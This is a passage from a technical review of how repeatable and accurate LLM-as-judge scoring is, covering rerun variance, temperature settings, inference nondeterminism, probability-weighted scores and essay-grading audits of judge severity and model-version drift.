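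To see how many trials make a verdict stable, Yagubyan drew samples from the 50 trials and checked how often the majority of a sample matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6 percent of the time. About three trials were enough for 90 percent agreement, and 11 for 95 percent. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10 percent, it took 15 trials to reach 90 percent, and 50 were not enough to reach 95. These figures apply to choices between two texts, not to scores. They also measure how many trials it takes to find a judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

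The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions affected verdicts about as much as chance did. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. When Yagubyan reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, but when the judges compared the answers directly, they often picked the same winner repeatedly. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates differences that barely exist. The judges may instead have detected small differences that the ten-point scale could not show because nearly every score was 9 or 10. A judge that picks the same answer in 48 of 50 shuffled trials is responding to something in the text, though not necessarily its quality.

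The study's main weakness is its judges. Both were small, inexpensive models from one company, and both were well behind the best models available by the time the results came out in June 2026.

### Three runs of three open models

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested larger models with openly available weights: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters. Each model graded the same material three times with the same prompt and settings. In SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the model labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. In MT-Bench, it reads two chatbot conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie.

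| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha on SummaC | Krippendorff's alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement, and only Qwen 3 on SummaC came close. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict across all three runs in 61.3 percent of cases.

Haldar and Hockenmaier used alpha because it corrects for matches that happen by chance, which plain agreement includes. On MT-Bench, human raters reached 0.827 on plain accuracy but only 0.478 on alpha.

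Qwen 3 agreed with itself on MT-Bench somewhat more than people agreed with one another. No one rated the same item twice in any of these collections, so it is unknown whether people would agree with themselves any better.

The part of the study closest to skill scoring had models mark four qualities of a summary from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their marks well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models repeated them poorly for fluency. This may be partly because modern summaries are mostly fluent, as Gupta and Kumar's were, and alpha falls when marks bunch together.

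Llama 3.1 was also the least accurate of the three judges on SummaC. Its accuracy against human labels averaged 59 percent, where guessing would give 50, compared with 79 percent for Qwen 3. A model that can barely do a task has little basis for giving the same verdict each time. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised every judge's accuracy by one to three percentage points. The gain is small because a vote can only correct errors that vary from run to run.

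Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had raised the problem earlier in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024). They asked three judges to choose the best of five answers to each question and repeated this 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the software's random draws. Agreement among the judges, calculated for each repetition, ranged from 0.167 to 1. Half of the values fell between 0.395 and 0.469 and the extremes were rare, but a researcher who ran the comparison once could have reported any of these values.

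They also warned against what they call "fixed randomness". If the software reuses the same seed, the judge may return the same score every time. That score is still only one sample from the range of scores the judge could have given, even though the repetition makes it look settled.

### Judges that repeat themselves well

Some judges in more recent tests are much steadier. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) used a model to check answers to questions that call for a list of facts, such as the awards a film won. Software pairs each item in the answer with an item in the reference list, and the judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether they match. The score combines how many of the answer's items are right with how much of the reference list it covers. The judge graded 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models, five times each, at temperature 0.7. Depending on the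 Claude model, 86.3 to 89.9 percent of the answers got the same score all five times.

Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because an answer with nothing right in it is hard to grade inconsistently. About 39 percent of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose answers changed score most often, scored zero. If all the changes were among its other answers, between a fifth and a quarter of those changed score at least once. That is still good for a judge that had five chances to differ, often on several list items each time.

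Judges are even more consistent when they decide one narrow point at a time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked answers about software projects against specific rubric items. It made each of 510 decisions five times and reached the same verdict all five times on 99.2 percent of them. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) had GPT-5 decide 100 yes-or-no items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, five times each. Its decisions varied on 2 percent of Sonnet's items and 9 percent of Qwen's. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from vague criteria.

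Some judges are inconsistent even on narrow questions. SummaC also calls for a yes-or-no answer, and Llama 3.1 had an alpha of only 0.33 on it. Consistency depends on the model's strength and the temperature too. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an ICC of 0.977 over three runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), but those runs were at temperature zero, where less variation is expected.

Grades can also be consistent on a broader task. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten computer graphics exams and then regrade 15 of them a week later. The ICC for the total marks was 0.96. It probably helped that the judge had a detailed marking scheme, that the students differed widely in ability, and that each total added up the marks for seven questions. Drawings had the worst results on three of the study's four measures.

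Grading a skill usually resembles the looser tasks more than the narrow ones. A judge could give the same answer nearly every time when asked whether a skill's description specifies when to use it. Rating the clarity of the instructions from 1 to 5 requires much more judgment, and giving a single score for overall quality requires even more.

### Why averages hold still when single scores move

A judge can give almost the same average every time while changing many of the individual scores. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, showed this with Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult coding and mathematics requests. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to each request, reading each pair in both orders. Yorke ran the same setup three times in one day, at temperature zero. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but an average of 21.2 percent of requests changed outcome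 between runs, for instance from a win to a tie.

The changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 of nearly 500 requests changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, a net movement of seven. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each change, a net movement of about ten would have been typical.

Random errors in numerical scores cancel in the same way. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models in German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items ten times on each of four criteria, such as whether an answer is faithful to its source. On a scale from 0 to 1, an individual item's scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054. If the errors are independent, an error of 0.05 per item shrinks to about 0.0035 in the average of 200 items, because random error falls with the square root of the number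 of scores. The averages were steady, with 95 percent intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. In ListQA, where each average covers more than 9,000 answers, the averages from the five runs differed by at most 0.0017.

Researchers who compare models usually need only the average score, so a noisy judge may be good enough. But small changes in that average can alter the ranking when competitors are close. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, the model that Yorke tested ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three runs.

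Someone who grades a single prompt gets one score with all of its noise, because there are no other items to average out the error. If a score out of 100 for a skill varied as much as the individual items in MÖVE, its standard deviation would be four or five points, and an 82 could easily become a 78 or an 86 on a second grading. Tessl's quality percentage averages eight marks, which should reduce the noise somewhat. But when a judge writes several marks in one reply, an unusually harsh reading can lower all of them together, and averaging does not remove that shared error.

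The person can have the judge grade the same text several times and average the scores. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), a paper on scoring the quality of journal articles, explains why this helps even when a judge gives only whole numbers. In its example, human experts gave one article a 4 and another a 3. The model gave the better article 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the other article five 3s. A single grading of each would most likely have produced a tie, but the averages of 3.2 and 3.0 put the articles in the right order.

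Repeated grading does not remove a judge model's consistent tendencies. When Dalerci and colleagues had three models score the same items, the spread between judges was two to four times as large as the spread between one judge's repeats. On faithfulness, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three scores for 90 percent of the items, because it required explicit support in the source where another judge accepted a reasonable inference.

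Verdicts also change more often when the comparison is close. In Yorke's reruns, the outcome changed for 43.4 percent of requests whose two answers had tied in a separate run, and for about 5 percent of those where one answer had been clearly better. A prompt that is plainly good or plainly bad will probably get a similar verdict each time. The noise matters most for texts close to a cutoff, where a person or company most needs the score to decide.

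Scores can become steadier without becoming more informative. Yorke also had GPT-4.1 give its verdict with shorter instructions and without writing out any reasoning. The share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21.2 to 5.6 percent. But the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent, so part of the improvement may have come from the judge telling fewer answers apart.

### Repeat gradings of skills

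No published study appears to have asked a judge to grade the quality of the same prompts or skills several times and reported how much the scores varied. *SkillEval* scored skill documents five times and got identical results, but it calculates its scores from a model's internal activity instead of asking a judge for a number.

The closest evidence concerns security. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested scanners meant to keep malicious skills out of public libraries. Four of them used a language model, in this case Qwen3.6, and each scanned seven collections of skills three times. Depending on the scanner and the collection, the verdict changed between runs for 1.2 to 64.3 percent of skills. Coin tosses would have given 75 percent, because three tosses all match only a quarter of the time.

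As with Arena-Hard, much of this did not show in the overall results. The study measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.02 or less in 23 of the 28 combinations of scanner and collection. On one collection, 31.9 percent of the scanner AI-Infra-Guard's verdicts changed at least once, but its F1 averaged 0.891 with a standard deviation of only 0.011.

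All four scanners used the same model, so the differences between them must come from how they used it. One of them, skill-scanner, combines fixed rules with the model's findings and keeps the more serious rating when both flag the same problem. Its verdicts changed for 1.2 to 16.3 percent of skills. AI-Infra-Guard reviews its own findings and can dismiss them, and its verdicts changed for 11.2 to 64.3 percent. Skillspector, whose verdicts also changed often, has the model filter a list of findings, adds up points for those that remain and blocks the skill if the total reaches a threshold, so dropping one finding can reverse the verdict. Quality reviewers that add up marks and block skills below a minimum score have the same weakness.

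These percentages are weak evidence of how much a quality score would vary. The scanners were deciding whether a skill was dangerous, and attackers write malicious skills to look harmless, which probably makes borderline cases more common. All four scanners were least consistent on a collection of skills that earlier researchers had found in public libraries and labelled malicious. A judge might score an ordinary skill with a few vague steps more consistently, or it might keep switching between a 3 and a 4.

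## What changes when the temperature is set to zero

The usual remedy for a judge that switches between two scores is to set its temperature to zero. This removes the random draw that picks each word and digit of the reply, but other sources of variation remain. The reader also can no longer see how close the judge came to giving a different score.

### From probabilities to a printed score

Before a language model writes a digit, it computes a number called a logit for every piece of text that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it as

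p_i = e^(y_i / T) / Σ_j e^(y_j / T)

where p_i is the probability of candidate i, y_i is its logit, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidates. A low temperature widens the gaps between candidates and a high one narrows them. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the candidate with the highest logit.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge gives a skill a 6 with probability 0.15, a 7 with probability 0.45 and an 8 with probability 0.40. Other temperatures change the probabilities as follows:

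| Temperature | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9% | 39.7% | 37.4% | 7.15 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 7.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 52.6% | 41.6% | 7.36 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 7.24 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.00 | 0 |

At temperature 1, two gradings of this skill would differ about six times in ten. At 0.1, nearly a quarter of the gradings would still be an 8, because the model gives 7 only a slightly higher probability than 8. At zero the score is always 7, and the author gets no sign that an 8 was almost as likely.

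A trivial edit could then move the score by a whole point. If rewording one sentence changed the probability of a 7 to 0.42 and that of an 8 to 0.43, the mean would rise only from 7.25 to 7.28, but the printed score would jump from 7 to 8. The author would probably think the edit was a real improvement.

Many judges write out their reasons before the score, and the software samples those words too. As a result, the score at temperature zero may differ from the one the judge gives most often when its output is sampled. Suppose a judge's review opens by noting a missing check in 55 percent of sampled runs, after which it gives a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. In the other 45 percent, it opens by praising the clear steps and always gives an 8. The skill then gets an 8 in about 67 percent of sampled runs. At temperature zero, the software picks the more likely opening and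 then the more likely digit, so the score is 7 every time.

### Why hosted models still vary

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely word, so it should give the same text the same score every time. In practice, the output of hosted models, which a company runs on its own servers for many customers at once, often varies. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times for 99.6 percent of questions about following directions, but for only 50 percent of college mathematics questions. The study tested older models on answering questions rather than grading texts, but models that grade texts also run on the same kinds of servers.

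The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition changes from one request to the next. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The article also shows that a model's calculations normally don't depend on the order in which parallel processors finish,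 which is a more common explanation for the differences.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

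People who run a judge on their own machines can therefore get exactly repeatable scores. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running open models, added the fix. Atil and colleagues also got identical results from a small Llama model by running it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations.

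Rounding can change which word a judge picks only when the top two candidates are almost equally likely. This is more likely to happen when the judge writes a page of reasons than when it writes just a digit, because it makes hundreds of choices instead of one, and a single different word early on can change the rest of the review. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small early rounding differences lead to different chains of thought and sometimes different answers.

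Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which covered eight versions of the judge's instructions, fit this explanation. In the four versions where the judge reasoned first, 17.7 to 21.2 percent of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0 to 7.0 percent in the four where it gave only a verdict. Under Arena-Hard's own criteria, the verdict-only versions also dropped some other instructions, which could account for part of the difference. The comparison is cleaner under Yorke's alternative criteria, which put accuracy first. With those criteria, the rate was 19.3 percent when the judge reasoned first and 2.0 percent when it gave only a verdict.

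The input can also change without the user's knowledge. Some systems add the current date to the instructions that a model receives before the user's text. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that outputs were identical across runs when this date stayed fixed. Someone who grades a skill on Monday and again on Friday may therefore send the judge two slightly different requests, even if every visible setting is the same.

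### How steady judges are at zero

Yagubyan repeated the comparisons between pairs of answers at temperature zero, with ten trials per question. The average share of trials that went against the most common verdict fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still varied on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them half the trials went against the most common verdict.

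Yagubyan suggests that rounding and batching caused the remaining changes. The order of the two answers may also have contributed, since the main experiment shuffled it between trials. If the temperature-zero trials did the same, position bias alone could have changed the verdicts, even if the judge always gave the same verdict for the same input. The experiment also didn't collect 1-to-10 scores at temperature zero, so it doesn't show how much steadier those scores would become.

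Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models repeat each comparison of answers ten times at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform, with the answers always in the same order. The chance that two runs of the same comparison would give different results ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one test set to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. These figures may be slightly low because the platform could have returned some stored replies instead of running the model again.

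On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict on every run in 87.5 percent of comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, so a single rerun that gives the same verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict in a close case is stable.

Ayyagari also had the judges score individual answers from 1 to 10. Gemini changed 11.4 percent of its scores for opening answers at least once in ten runs, and the standard deviation for one answer averaged 0.11 points. That is far below the roughly 0.6 points Yagubyan found at temperature 1, but the judges and answers were different, and Gemini's average score of 9.58 left little room for variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.64 and was less steady. When Ayyagari used each judge's scores to decide which of two models had answered better, the result changed between runs in 14.7 percent of cases for Sonnet, 5.4 percent for Gemini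 and 0.7 percent for Haiku.

Essay grading is closer to skill grading, because the judge applies a broad rubric to a whole document. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had eleven models grade 125 essays three times at temperature zero and compared the variation with that at 0.7, the main study's setting. Using 0.7 instead of zero accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, and one judge gave every essay the same score all three times at zero.

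For the judge whose variance fell by 38 percent, the other 62 percent remained at temperature zero. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it would have fallen by only about a fifth. The judges returned a short list of marks with almost no room for written reasons, so long reasoning probably doesn't explain the remaining variance.

These tests don't show whether the score at temperature zero is more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using a judge to decide whether news summaries matched their articles: a single run at temperature 0.6, a majority vote of three such runs, and a run with no sampling. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

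| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

In the table, temperature zero did not make any of the three judges more accurate, while a vote over repeated runs helped all three. Haldar and Hockenmaier go further and conclude that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate, but the evidence for that is thin, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the typical difference between sampled runs. If a judge wrote only its verdict, a vote over many runs would usually match the answer at temperature zero, because the likeliest verdict would also be the most common. A judge that reasons first can reason differently in each run, so a vote can correct a mistake that the judge would repeat every time at temperature zero.

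### Models that no longer accept the setting

Some of the newest models don't let users set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 instructs developers to leave out the temperature setting. Developers also cannot turn off the model's thinking mode, in which the model determines when and how much to reason. The previous version required the temperature to be 1 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

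The restriction began with earlier models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says it ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. A grading tool built for an older judge model could keep requesting a temperature of zero through such a service after an upgrade, and its users might never learn that the setting no longer works.

Anyone who runs an open model directly can still set the temperature to zero, as the Qwen and Llama tests show. With a model like Fable 5.2, anyone who wants a steadier score has to have the model grade the text several times and average the results.

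### Averaging over the probabilities

A score can also reflect the judge's uncertainty instead of hiding it if each possible score is weighted by the probability the judge gives it, a method Girrbach and colleagues tested. For the skill in the first example, the weighted score is 6 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.45 + 8 × 0.40 = 7.25. After the trivial edit it is 7.28, so a negligible change in the judge's probabilities no longer moves the score by a full point.

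G-Eval, a grading method that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, took this approach. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, it set GPT-4's temperature to 1, sampled 20 scores for each text, and weighted the scores by their probabilities. Repeated sampling can estimate the probabilities when a provider doesn't reveal them, since a score with a probability of 0.40 should appear in about 8 of 20 gradings. For the example skill, the average of 20 gradings would have a standard error of about 0.16 points, and the average of five about 0.31. When the probabilities are available, one call gives the weighted score with no error from sampling the digit.

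However, an average doesn't show how the probabilities are spread. A judge that puts all its probability on 7 and a judge that splits it evenly between 5 and 9 both produce 7.0, although the skill with the split score needs review far more. Publishing the standard deviation next to the average would show the difference.

Weighting the digits from one call does little about variation in the reasoning, because the judge has already written one line of argument by the time it gives a score. In the earlier example of the two openings, the weighted score would be 7.4 after the critical opening and 8.0 after the favourable one. The average over both is 7.67, and estimating it requires several separate reviews.

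Averaging also cannot correct a judge that is always too strict. In Sunkavalli's audit, no judge's average essay mark changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, so a harsh judge was about as harsh at either setting.

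## Essay grading, where scores repeat well and are still wrong

Repeated gradings by the same judge can't show that the judge is too strict. That requires scores from another source, and people, some of them trained raters, have marked thousands of essays. Like a skill, an essay is a whole document that a judge can grade against a rubric. But agreement with human readers can't show whether a skill helps an agent.

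### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli's tests at temperature zero were a small part of a larger audit, in which twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded essays three times each. One set contained 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each received marks from 0 to 200 on five competencies, for a total out of 1,000. The human marks came from essay-correction websites, which don't record who gave them. The other set contained 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a collection released for a 2012 competition. Two trained raters had independently scored each of those essays. Only eleven of the models graded the English set, because the provider had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4 by then.

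Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards, but the only record of the plan's date is in Sunkavalli's own files.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Judges differ substantially in severity | Supported |
| Correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with people | Not supported |
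| Judges show more halo than trained raters | Narrowly supported, then reversed in a better-matched check |
| A judge's repeated scores are consistent | Supported |
| Judges are as accurate as a second trained rater | Not supported |
| New versions change severity but not agreement with people | Refuted, because agreement changed too |

### Severity

On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below them. The 219-point gap between them is equivalent to more than one 40-point step on every competency. The human marks, which come from a website, are an imperfect standard, but the gap doesn't depend on them because both judges graded the same essays.

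People often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but correlation ignores any constant difference between the two. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both reached 0.53, although their average scores were 149 points apart.

Trained people differ much less. On each set of ASAP essays, the two raters' average scores differed by at most about 1 percent of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. Eleven judges will tend to spread wider than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

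A judge's severity also changes with the task. Llama 3.3 was lenient on the Portuguese essays but scored the English ones lower than the raters did, by an average of 19 percent of the score range. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese but not in English. A correction made for one rubric may therefore be wrong for another. The three judges that graded the same 145 skills also differed in severity.

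A judge can be strict about some qualities and not others. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had Llama 3.1 70B grade essays by people learning English. On a five-point scale, it scored grammar about one point below the human marks but cohesion only 0.12 below. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) had found ChatGPT stricter than people. The human graders seemed to overlook spelling and grammar mistakes that the models penalised.

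Some of this strictness may come from missing context. Kucia and colleagues point out that human raters adjust their expectations to the writer's age and background, but the prompts didn't include this information. A model scoring a skill may likewise apply an unsuitable standard if its prompt doesn't specify which agent the skill is for or how capable that agent is.

### Halo

Halo occurs when a grader's general impression of an essay affects the score on every criterion. For example, a grader who likes the essay's argument may also give it a higher score for grammar. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between criteria after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's severity.

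The planned comparison gave an average of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained raters, but it compared Portuguese essays with English ones graded on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges grade the same two sets of English essays as the raters, on the same criteria. On one set, the median judge's value was 0.19 and the two raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median judge's value was 0.37 and the raters' values were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the values depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted, and the earlier calculation had given the same raters values between 0 and 0.26.

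Judges show some halo effect, and asking about one criterion at a time reduces it. When Sunkavalli scored each competency in a separate call, the median halo effect for six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16. NVIDIA's skill judge, which returns nine marks in one reply, might also improve if it scored each one separately.

### What repetition leaves behind

Every judge graded every ENEM essay three times, so Sunkavalli could use generalizability theory to split the variation in scores by source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which applied the method to a Chinese-language exam, explains that it divides measurement error into parts due to raters, tasks and occasions, while older methods treat error as a single quantity.

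| Source of variation in ENEM scores | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Each judge's overall severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Each judge's severity on particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Each judge's response to particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeats by the same judge | 1,877 | 7.8% |

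Sunkavalli measures how consistent a judge is with itself using a version of the ICC for the average of k gradings:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k)

The scores are highly reliable as measured by φ. With the variances in the table, φ is 0.88 for one grading and 0.96 for three. When φ was calculated separately for each judge, it reached 0.80 with one grading for nine judges and with two gradings for the other three.

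But averaging reduces only the last row of the table, the variation between repeats. Sunkavalli's summary is that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The three rows for judges add up to 7,764, and the repeats bring the total to 9,641. The square root of that total is about 98, so a single grading by one of these judges typically differs from the panel's average view of an essay by about 98 points. If the judge graded the essay a thousand times, the average would still typically be off by about 88 points, the square root of 7,764.

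The 88 points may underestimate the error, because this method only compares the judges with one another. If all twelve marked down the same kind of good essay, their shared error would appear in the table as a difference between essays.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar effect when one model voted several times on which of two answers was better. On one test set, the Qwen3 judges' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes, so extra votes barely changed their accuracy.

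### Judges against trained raters

Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error, measured against the human scores, with the typical difference between the two trained raters. A judge's error was smaller than that difference on only one of the four sets of English essays, long narratives, where Qwen3-32B had a typical error of 2.63 points and the raters differed by 2.74. On the other three sets, the best judge's error was 33, 35 and 88 percent larger than the difference between the raters. These comparisons slightly favor the judges, because the best of the eleven was picked after the results were known.

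The language models came closer to human standards when ranking essays. Depending on the essay set, the best model correlated with one human rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two human raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

Correcting for a judge's severity removes only part of the error. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average offset from the human marks on a small number of ENEM essays and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays, and to 160 with 100.

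With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays in the collection passed on their human marks but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. After correction with 100 essays, the model wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

These results may understate what judges can do, because Sunkavalli's judges could not reason before scoring and newer models have come out. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models matched human raters in accuracy and consistency on Estonian exam essays, although it still recommends leaving final decisions to people.

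### Consistent judges that miss what matters

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest test of this kind, had 21 models make about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero, mostly choosing between two answers. It presented each pair in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias, at 0.192, meaning one position won about 69 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

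Repeating a comparison in the same order would never reveal this bias, because the judge would make the same mistake each time. Most of the models were much less biased, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004.

Norman and colleagues also found that correcting for chance lowered agreement with people by about 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement of 84.9 percent became a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of that drop, because they put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77. Disagreements over ties may account for much of the rest, since the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties and kappa appears to include them.

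A judge can also be consistent because it fails to respond to changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits affected only style or format. Others changed the correct verdict, and human annotators decided what those edits did to the claim. At cutoffs where style and format edits rarely mattered, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of those edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have reversed it.

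The judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations than when it had been made firmer, for example by removing the conditions behind a finding. Deleting the condition for a step in a skill is a similar edit that could mislead an agent without changing the skill's score.

Consistent mistakes can even raise a reliability coefficient. In the test of Claude Haiku 4.5 against error-free verdicts, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* found that nearly all of Haiku's errors were accepting points that the answers didn't contain. Haiku accepted 10.4 percent of the missing points and rejected only 0.1 percent of those present. The coefficient was 0.52, whereas it would have averaged 0.47 if the same number of errors had occurred at random.

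A panel of language models can likewise be more reliable than human raters while agreeing with them only moderately. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), 17 small open models rated 1,600 news summaries. The panel's reliability was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for eight human raters, partly because the panel had more members. But the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 with only the larger models and the expert raters.

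### When the judge changes

Providers regularly replace models, and the new version may grade the same text differently. On the ENEM essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite, and Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3. All five differences were larger than chance would explain, and the newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient.

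A school that graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 could therefore see a drop of 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. That is equivalent to about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If a registry lists a skill at 80 in March and 67 in June, readers can't tell whether the skill got worse unless they know which judge and version produced each score.

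A version name may not be enough, because a provider can change the software behind it. To check for this, Sunkavalli had the judges regrade the same 12 essays during the study. Someone who switches versions can also grade the same texts with both and compare the scores. In simulations with the audit's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100.

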